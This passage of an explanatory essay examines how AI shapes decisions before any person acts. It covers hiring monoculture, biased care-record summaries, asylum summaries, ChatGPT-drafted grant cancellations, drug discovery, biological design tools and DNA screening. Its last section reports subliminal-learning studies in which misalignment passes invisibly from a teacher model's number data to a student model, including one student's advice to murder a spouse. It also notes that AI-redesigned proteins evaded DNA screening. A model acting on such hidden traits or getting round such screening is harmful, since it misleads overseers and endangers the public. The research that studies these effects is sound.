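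Researchers call this reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can make hiring worse overall even if the shared tool is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In an invented example, two employers each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is strong, and each employer is equally likely to choose first. A tool available to both ranks the strong candidate first 70% of the time, second 20% and last 10%. For each employer's own recruiter, the figures are 65%, 23% and 12%. Each employer is more likely to hire the strong candidate by using the tool, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they hire the top two names on a single list, and there is a 90% chance that one of them hires the strong candidate. If both use their own recruiters, and the recruiters make mistakes independently,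 the chance is about 92%, because the second recruiter often picks the strong candidate when the first has missed them.

Employers' mistakes can overlap even when they buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data were reliably more likely to fail the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups, so an audit for racial or gender bias could miss much of it. Results were mixed when systems shared an underlying general-purpose model, and depended on how developers had adapted it. All three models in Wilson and Caliskan's simulation are based on one such model, Mistral 7B. Three employers could therefore buy different tools built on the same model, though that alone doesn't prove that the tools would reject the same applicants.

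Complete independence between employers' decisions is also an unrealistic standard. Human recruiters read the same CVs and often share the same prejudices, so some people were rejected everywhere long before employers used AI. A shared tool is at least easier to correct, because one update can reach every employer that uses it.

Employers could also fill some interview slots at random. An employer with 50 slots might give 45 to the top-ranked applicants and draw the other five at random from the next 50. Borderline candidates would then no longer be rejected every time, and the five interviews would help show whether the tool had underrated them.

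## Systems that summarise evidence or draft documents for decision-makers

A selection tool determines which cases a person examines, and a summarising tool similarly determines which facts they see within a case. Although the summary makes no recommendation, an official who reads one page instead of sixty can weigh only the facts on that page, so the choice of facts partly determines the decision.

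A summary can be wrong because it states something false or because it leaves something out, and people catch false statements more easily. If a summary lists an applicant's working hours as thirty a week, the official may notice a different figure on the application form, and the applicant can object if the refusal letter repeats the error. With an omission, neither of them has a statement to check or dispute. Finding an omission means reading the whole file, whereas checking 25 statements with page numbers might take a quarter of an hour. A one-page summary of a sixty-page file has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact matters to the decision the official has to make.

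### Invented sources in a government report

In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it because the draft cited fake research, Scroll.in reported. At least six of the 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the "most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified.

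There is no evidence that any decision relied on the invented sources. The policy was a draft for public consultation, and Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* reported that officials planned to remove the false references and reissue the draft with most of its proposals intact. Perhaps the proposals never depended on those sources, or perhaps nobody checked which of them did.

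Reporters could find these errors because anyone can look up a published reference. The same check would not have revealed a study that the drafters' AI tool had omitted, even if that study was the best evidence against one of the proposals.

### Social-care records with the gender changed

One way to detect omissions is to give a model two versions of the same record that differ in a single respect. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers at a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used a language model to swap the gender of the person in each record, and discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length. The final set of 617 pairs also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because they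 wouldn't describe a comparable situation after the swap.

Four models then summarised both versions of every record at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, while BART and T5, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. Because the paired records used the same terms equally often, any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the model. The table shows how often the newer models' summaries used terms on three themes.

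| Theme | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used physical-health terms about 5% more often for men than for women, and mental-health terms about 8% more often. It also described men's difficulties more bluntly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. All three differences are statistically significant, but none of the corresponding differences for Llama 3 is. The older models also showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma.

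An average gap of 5% can hide large losses in individual records. In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". That statement is true, so a social worker who checked it against the record would find nothing to correct. Single pairs are weak evidence of bias, though, because these models produce slightly different text each time they run, so the case for bias rests on the totals.

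Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for one gender instead of omitting them for the other. A search for 54 medical terms across all the summaries found only 18 invented mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities. A regulator that tested these models only for false statements would therefore have passed Gemma.

The study tested only texts, and no social worker read the summaries or used them to allocate care. Rickman argues that workers might judge a woman's needs to be less urgent than those of an otherwise identical man. That is plausible, but a worker who visits Mrs Smith at home will see that she can't climb the stairs. Rickman expects such visits to reduce the effect but not remove it. Researchers could test this by randomly giving social workers one summary from each pair and comparing the hours of care they recommend. The records were also short, at no more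 than 500 words, and newer models may behave differently.

Even so, a use-based system would put Gemma and Llama 3 in the same tier if a care service bought either one for the same purpose. The service could find out which model to avoid only by testing their outputs.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has tried its Asylum Case Summarisation tool on real cases. The tool uses a language model to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first trial and 45 in the second, and each time a comparison group of 15 worked without it. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

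Staff with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. The Home Office describes this as a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. Before staff used the summaries, technical specialists checked every one and removed 9% of them for being inaccurate or leaving out information. Staff handled those cases in the usual way.

The department defends the tool by saying that it helps decision-makers without replacing any part of their work. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. None of the 11 users interviewed after the second trial thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

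Critics reply that this doesn't deal with omissions. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, warns that missing information could affect outcomes in ways that are "neither transparent nor predictable", and asks how the faulty summaries were distributed across nationalities and languages. Applicants also can't point out omissions from a summary they don't know exists, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* notes that the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses the tools.

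The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because specialists removed the faulty summaries before any decision-maker saw them. The check on decision quality therefore covered only the remaining summaries. It couldn't show what happens when someone relies on a bad one, which is what the transmission rate measures. The Home Office also doesn't give the number of decisions reviewed. If the tool spoiled one decision in 50, a sample of 100 would contain about two of them, too few to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. Users' reports of their own independence add little, given how poorly participants in the hiring experiment judged theirs.

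A decision-maker returning to a case she already knows can reasonably use a summary to refresh her memory. But if she has never read the transcript, some of the 23 minutes saved may come from reading it less closely. The pilot summaries were also harder to check because they gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot simple and could add them later.

Specialists can't easily keep screening summaries on a large scale. If a specialist needs more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a fifty-page transcript, the check takes more time than the tool saves. Without the check, about one summary in 11 would reach a decision-maker with a fault, if the fault rate stayed the same. Some decision-makers would notice the fault, but the pilot doesn't show how many.

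In spring 2026, a minister answering a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* said the Home Office had not put the tool into operational use. Outsiders may not learn much more about the trials, because ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the information regulator on 8 June, allowed the department to withhold material about the evaluation. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for an independent investigation, an entry for each tool in the government's register of algorithms, and remedies for affected applicants.

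### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

AI can also draft the reasons for a decision. In April 2025 US officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums. In the ruling on the resulting lawsuits, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

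The agency's staff had rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created that year, then looked for more grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no with a brief explanation, and he didn't define DEI. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of plastics in American cities, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts.

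Fox copied the answers into the final spreadsheets as the "DEI Rationale" for each grant. Nobody told the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare grants whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but the two employees refused and sent the cancellation notices in his name.

According to McMahon, 1,057 grants ended solely because they had a DEI label, which could come from the staff ratings or from ChatGPT. The government couldn't identify a single case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and kept the grant. ChatGPT supplied the stated reason for many cancellations, but it may have changed few outcomes, because the officials also cancelled most of the grants that had no label. Their lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and they spared only about 40. If none of those 40 had a label, the officials cancelled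 roughly 420 of 460 unlabelled grants, or 91%. A grant that ChatGPT had labelled wrongly would probably have ended anyway, so by this rough estimate the transmission rate was only about 0.09.

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. She rejected this argument because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She ordered the government to rescind the cancellation notices. The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

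This is good evidence that rules on the final decision are enough, since the court held the officials responsible without needing an AI risk tier. But it took a lawsuit to uncover ChatGPT's role. Neither the notices nor the 27 documents that the government first gave the court mentioned it. It came out only after McMahon ordered fuller disclosure, which produced about 3,700 more documents. A scholar with a single cancelled grant and no lawyer would have had little chance of finding out.

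### Three summaries of one file

Several rules treat organising information more leniently than influencing an outcome. To test that distinction, suppose the medical file in the benefits office contains 20 documents. In a two-year-old letter, a specialist explains that the applicant cannot sit or stand for more than 20 minutes. A recent note from her family doctor says that she is "managing well". Three tools summarise the file:

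- The first copies ten passages word for word, with page numbers. It includes the doctor's note and skips the letter.
- The second writes a neutral-looking digest, which says that the applicant has a long-term back condition and sees a specialist.
- The third describes all 20 documents in order of relevance. It reports the 20-minute limit accurately but puts the letter eighteenth because of its age.

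An official who reads only the first half-page could refuse the claim in all three cases.

| | Verbatim extracts | Neutral-looking digest | Digest ordered by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool write new text? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it leave out the 20-minute limit? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it openly rank the evidence? | No | No | Yes |
| How can the official find the limit? | By reading the file | By following up the mention of a specialist | By reading to the end |

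EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that lawyers who examined the asylum tools objected that the tools create new text "rather than simply indexing or organising" existing information. By that standard, the verbatim extracts are the safest of the three summaries, but an official who reads them cannot tell that the letter exists. A rule against ranking, like the one in the European Commission's draft on preparatory tasks, applies most clearly to the third summary, the only one that contains the decisive fact. The extracts also involve ranking, because the tool had to choose ten passages and leave out the rest.

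A narrower definition of organising, close to the Commission's example about visa files, would work better. Under it, a tool organises a file only if it keeps every document and arranges them by a rule, such as date order, that doesn't depend on their bearing on the decision. None of the three summaries meets that definition. Even date order can affect a tired reader, but the official knows the rule and can go straight to the specialist's letters.

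This definition would treat every useful summary as an influence on the outcome, including harmless ones, so it suits a light duty to test for omissions better than the full set of high-risk duties. The benefits office could run each tool on 200 closed files in which staff have identified the decisive fact, and count how often that fact is missing from the part of the summary that officials read. This would measure each tool's error rate without putting any applicant at risk, but the office would need a separate test of what its officials do when the fact is missing.

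## Systems that choose research questions, molecules and biological designs

A laboratory that asks an AI which molecules to test has no known answers to check its suggestions against, because it is looking for something nobody knows yet. A benefits office, by comparison, can test a summarising tool on closed files because its staff know which fact was decisive. If the laboratory's AI passes over the best molecule, nobody challenges the omission. Regulators still leave this stage of research mostly alone, with good reason, because a proposed molecule goes through years of testing before it reaches a patient.

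### How regulators treat drug discovery

The FDA draft guidance that proposed the matrix of influence and consequence excludes drug discovery, even though it describes discovery as normally part of a drug's life cycle. It also excludes AI that only makes a company's internal work more efficient, for example by allocating resources, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

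The European Medicines Agency (EMA) includes drug discovery in its work on AI but may treat it lightly. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* introduces a reflection paper that covers AI use from drug discovery until after a medicine goes on sale. According to an earlier draft of that paper, AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact "if non-optimal performance only affects the developer".

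EFPIA's *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) quotes that sentence with approval. EFPIA, which represents Europe's drug industry, argues that the AI Act's research exemption covers any system used solely for medicines research and development. It adds that even without the exemption, most of these systems couldn't be high-risk, because neither the product laws nor the Annex III list mentions them. The second argument is safer because it also covers general chatbots.

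EFPIA wants the medicines regulator to oversee AI in proportion to its influence on patient safety and regulatory decisions. It opposes rules requiring companies to submit a model's architecture, training data and logs, partly because these often belong to an outside supplier. A regulator who later wanted to know why a company chose one molecule over another might therefore have little evidence to examine.

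### The argument that trials are enough

Discovery tools are treated lightly because they produce only proposals. Before a drug can be sold, the company has to test it in the laboratory, usually in animals, and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 seeks to confirm this in more patients. A regulator then reviews the results. These tests measure what the molecule does, so it doesn't matter whether a chemist or a computer proposed it. A bad proposal wastes the developer's money, which the developer already has a strong incentive to avoid.

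This is a much better check than a supervisor rereading a summary, and most drug candidates fail it. Beasley (2026) reports in *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* that regulators approve only around 12%, a rate that has changed little in decades.

Drugs discovered with AI have succeeded in later trials at about the usual rate. The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports their results: 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The usual success rates are about 70% and 33%, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

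*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as how the body absorbs it, and AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI hasn't yet made this outcome much easier to predict.

However, with only ten compounds, 4 successes are consistent with a true Phase 2 success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the results come from the companies' own announcements.

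Results for individual drugs are similarly mixed. One of the more encouraging is for rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a disease that scars the lungs. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a 12-week trial in China that divided 71 adults among three dosing schedules and a placebo. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 ml more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Each group had only about 18 people, so the result justifies little more than a larger trial.

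Some AI-discovered drugs have clearly failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists other failures, including REC-994, for which Recursion reported limited efficacy.

*AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes a review in a leading journal that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". In mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI still listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, although whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed.

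These disappointments support the regulators' position, because trials usually reveal when a drug proposed by AI doesn't work. The phrase "only affects the developer" is slightly too generous, since trials detect harm by exposing volunteers to it, but the rules on trials protect those volunteers whether or not AI proposed the drug.

### Useful drugs that nobody tests

Trials can only examine the molecules that reach them. Suppose a company has 10,000 candidate molecules for a disease, of which 20 would make useful medicines, and it can test only 200. Its chemists' usual method would select 8 of the 20, while an AI tool selects 12. If the later trials are accurate, no patient receives a bad drug, and the company finds four more medicines than its chemists would have. But the tool has also discarded eight useful molecules, which no trial will reveal.

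The tool is clearly an improvement for one company, but the comparison changes if five companies search the same 10,000 molecules, as it does when employers share a hiring tool. The table assumes that the chemists and separately built tools make mistakes independently.

| Method | Useful drugs each company finds | Useful drugs found by at least one company |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's own chemists | 8 | 18.4 |
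| Five separately built AI tools | 12 | 19.8 |
| The same AI tool at all five companies | 12 | 12 |

With a shared tool, all five companies test the same 200 molecules and miss the same eight medicines. Every company does better than before, yet patients end up with about six fewer drugs. Real chemists' mistakes overlap too, so the true loss would be smaller. A company could also use its savings to test more molecules.

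An employer can check a shortlisting tool by reading a sample of rejected CVs, but sampling works badly for a tool that screens molecules. With eight useful molecules among 9,800 discarded ones, the company would have to test more than 1,200 to expect to find one. A better check would be to hide some known medicines among the candidates and count how many the tool discards. Even this would overstate the tool's performance if its training data included those medicines.

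The same problem arises later, when companies use AI to decide which drugs to drop. In July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease, and predicted no significant benefit. Novartis's late-stage trial then missed its goal, as Beasley reports. The prediction can be checked only because Novartis ran the trial. If companies cancel trials because of such predictions, no one will find out which predictions were wrong. And when most candidates fail, a tool can be right most of the time by always predicting failure.

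No law obliges a company to develop any particular molecule, and companies often drop promising drugs for commercial reasons. It would be odd to put a tool in a high-risk tier for doing the same thing more accurately. But trials show only whether the chosen drugs are safe and effective, not whether the tool chose well, which a regulator might also want to know.

### Missing patients and borrowed endpoints

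Trials are also a weaker check when they share a flaw with the tool. Suppose an AI looks for drug targets in genetic data that come almost entirely from people of European descent. It will tend to propose targets that matter in that population. If the company then recruits trial participants from the same population, the drug may pass, and doctors will discover its limits in other populations only after prescribing it. A more varied trial would expose the problem, but it wouldn't produce the different drug that better data might have led to.

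The FDA's draft warns that unrepresentative training data can introduce bias, and recommends using data from enough representative participants. But the draft excludes drug discovery, so this advice doesn't apply to the tool that picked the target.

A subtler problem can arise from the choice of endpoint, the outcome a trial uses to judge whether a drug works. A company might use a model to select a molecule because it lowers a certain protein in the blood, then use the same model to justify the protein as the trial's endpoint. If the protein has little to do with how patients feel or how long they live, the trial could succeed even though the drug is useless. The trial would test the model's prediction that the drug lowers the protein, but not its assumption that lowering the protein helps patients.

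Regulators are better prepared for this case. The FDA's draft guidance covers AI that helps to develop endpoints or recognise subtypes of a disease, and the agency can reject a poor endpoint. But it may not learn that the same model was used in choosing both the molecule and the measure of its success, because the guidance doesn't cover the choice of molecule. A question about this in the company's submission would take almost no effort.

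AI can also be part of the treatment that a trial tests. According to Primack and Rychlewski, Moderna and Merck have a Phase 3 trial in which AI chooses tumour targets for individual cancer patients. The trial evaluates the AI's choices together with the treatment, which is about as good a later check as an upstream system can have.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

An AI's influence can start even earlier, when a laboratory chooses a research question. In the best-known study of AI and research topics, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75%, as using AI methods. Its classifications agreed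 well with those of human experts.

To measure breadth, the researchers turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the furthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of a paper and c is the average position of its group. After 1,000 repetitions in each field, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

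Papers that cited the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI, which suggests that many researchers were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Individual scientists therefore have good reason to use AI, even if the field as a whole becomes narrower.

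The 4.63% figure comes from comparing equal samples of AI and non-AI papers. It doesn't measure change in science over time, although the paper's abstract can sound as if it does because it describes AI as shrinking the range of topics studied. If AI papers cluster in a few areas while other research continues as before, the range of science as a whole hasn't shrunk. The measure also depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, although a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, differed in the same direction.

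Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect. The most likely explanation in their data is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so researchers who use it work in those areas. This is still an upstream influence, but it differs from an AI recommending a question. Most of the papers predate chatbots, and the AI in them typically analysed data for a project that people had already chosen.

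Other studies find a similar concentration. In most fields covered by *When AI Meets Science* (2026), the share of papers on the five most common topics is 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among other papers.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and stayed closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work did. This is the most relevant evidence for a laboratory that lets an AI propose its questions. But it doesn't show what happens after researchers select from the ideas, and they might well choose the unusual ones.

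*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) offers respectable evidence on the other side. It analysed over a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as a combination of novelty and citations. Part of this may be an artefact, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. One of their measures rewards unusual combinations of references, and a biologist who uses an image-recognition model will cite both biology and computer science whether or not the idea is original. Their result doesn't contradict the one in *Nature*, since papers that use AI can each be more inventive than average while together covering less ground.

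The pattern may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which weak AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas, and only sufficiently capable AI makes novel research more attractive. Studies of papers written with older tools can't show whether current systems are that capable.

If the narrowing is real, it harms people whose diseases attract few researchers because data on those diseases are scarce. These people could never trace their loss to a particular tool, so risk tiers are poorly suited to addressing the harm. Funders could address the cause more directly by setting aside money to collect data in neglected areas.

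*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that when a laboratory pursues a question that an AI ranked first, a named researcher should answer for it, give reasons for pursuing it and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. The paper's reason is that nobody can observe whether a person really "chose" the question. The rule is sensible for questions the AI suggests, but nobody can answer for a question it never suggested, just as a recruiter cannot answer for candidates whom a screening tool left off the shortlist.

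### Biological design tools

The argument from clinical trials assumes that a developer wants to sell a medicine and needs permission to do so. Someone who wanted to cause harm would skip the trials. Biological design tools are AI models, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, that can help design or predict the properties of proteins, viruses and other biological material. Scientists use them to develop vaccines, enzymes and treatments, but some of the same abilities could help an attacker.

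Tiers based on intended use can miss the risk that such a tool will be misused. A provider can truthfully say that a protein-design model is for medical research, and the AI Act places foreseeable misuse outside a system's intended purpose. Protein design also isn't on the Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses. Adding it would put thousands of ordinary research projects in the high-risk tier and do little about a user who ignores the instructions.

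Lawmakers also try to identify dangerous models by counting the computing operations used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Specialist models need far fewer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model behind a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than one three-thousandth of the threshold. AlphaFold shows how much a small model can do in one field, though it is not an especially worrying tool itself.

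Even with more computing, a specialist model might not fall under these rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models cover models that can generate language, images or video and perform a wide range of tasks, so a model that outputs only protein sequences would probably be excluded. An American executive order of October 2023 set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below that threshold too, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

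Lowering the threshold further would catch more tools, but most of them would be harmless. A biological model's capabilities depend heavily on its training data and its task, and a large model of plant enzymes may be safer than a small one trained on human viruses. The thresholds in current law are a bad filter for specialist tools. They are meant for general-purpose models, which raise biological risks of their own by giving advice, and are a reasonable first filter for that purpose.

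A better approach is to assess each tool by what it can do. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried this in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They assessed 57 leading tools in eight categories, including protein design and the prediction of how pathogens behave, and placed 13 in the "red" group that most urgently needs attention. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

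The index relies on judgements about capabilities and doesn't measure how likely an attack is. To turn a design into a working weapon, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and many designs fail even for experts. These obstacles act as a later check, although nobody designed them as one and better AI assistance could weaken them.

The index could help governments be selective. If only 13 of 57 leading tools need urgent attention, a government could ask the developers of those 13 to test for dangerous abilities before release and limit access to identified researchers, while leaving the others alone. Developers can also act earlier. The team behind Evo 2, a large DNA model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Such measures come too late for a tool that is already open, because its developer can't recall the copies.

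### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most people who want to turn a digital design into biological material order the DNA from a specialist company. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. For malicious use, this screening is the nearest equivalent to a clinical trial, because it applies regardless of which AI tool, if any, produced the design. It also places very little burden on honest researchers.

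Software that screens DNA orders mostly judges a sequence by its resemblance to known threats, and AI can produce designs that resemble them less. Drug trials don't share this weakness because they observe what a drug does in the body. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. They warned the screening companies before publishing, and the updated software caught on average 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

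The result is encouraging because it shows how quickly screening can improve, but it also means that screening needs updating as design tools get better. A fixed legal standard that is adequate now could be out of date in a year.

The law lags behind the software. Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and the British government published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for screening and turn away customers a competitor may accept.

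In the United States, a 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported mandatory screening for federally funded institutions and called for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers. A restored framework would still not cover private buyers who receive no federal money.

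In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling DNA in the EU to screen orders. The requirement would apply to the order, so a regulator wouldn't first have to decide which risk tier the design tool belonged in.

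## Systems that generate training data for other models

A developer can inspect a training dataset without knowing much about the AI that produced it. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for the data they use. Whether these safeguards are enough depends partly on how much inspecting a dataset reveals about its effect on a model trained on it.

### Four roles in another model's training

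Language models now do much of the work that people used to do in preparing training data and judging results, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out. A firm training a customer-service assistant could use an existing model in four ways:

- to write sample conversations for the assistant to imitate
- to label which of two replies is better
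- to filter out conversations that look poor
- to grade the assistant's own attempts during training, so that it learns to produce whatever scores well

These tasks sound clerical, and none of them is on the AI Act's Annex III list. No one has to act on the output before it takes effect, because training adjusts the new model to fit the data or the scores. Someone may read a sample of the data before training or test the finished model afterward, but these checks catch only visible flaws.

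### A love of owls, learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls.

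When asked, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control students had also trained on numbers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, and it extended to a more worrying trait, misalignment. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one student gave the advice that Live Science used as its title, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

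*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes further checks from the original study. Other models couldn't identify the trait by reading the numbers, and putting the numbers in a model's prompt didn't reveal it either. Shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, which suggests that it lay in their order rather than in particular numbers.

### Why the starting model matters

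The original study also proved a theorem about one small training step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Teacher and student start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the teacher's training shifts its weights by Δ. Let J be a matrix recording how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. Then:

change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ

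student's first step towards those outputs ∝ JᵀJΔ

Multiplying the student's step by the teacher's shift shows whether they point the same way:

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's. It has some component in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs. This is true whatever the outputs are about.

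For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its single output is their sum. Training raises the teacher's first weight by 2 and lowers its second by 1, so the output rises by 1. A student trained to copy that output raises both weights by, say, 0.1. Its second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the two changes is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the student has still moved closer to the teacher. A student with different starting weights generally has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

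The theorem covers only the first of the many steps in real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a small image classifier through all of them. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy three teacher outputs that did not represent any digit, yet it classified 55% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, its training updates moved it very slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

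### How far the effect extends

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the effect with animals and then tried actors, politicians and chess moves. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, a student based on the Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, chess moves generally carried preferences less well than numbers, and one model, Ministral, hardly changed at all.

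Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished when all the weights were retrained. The effect also usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

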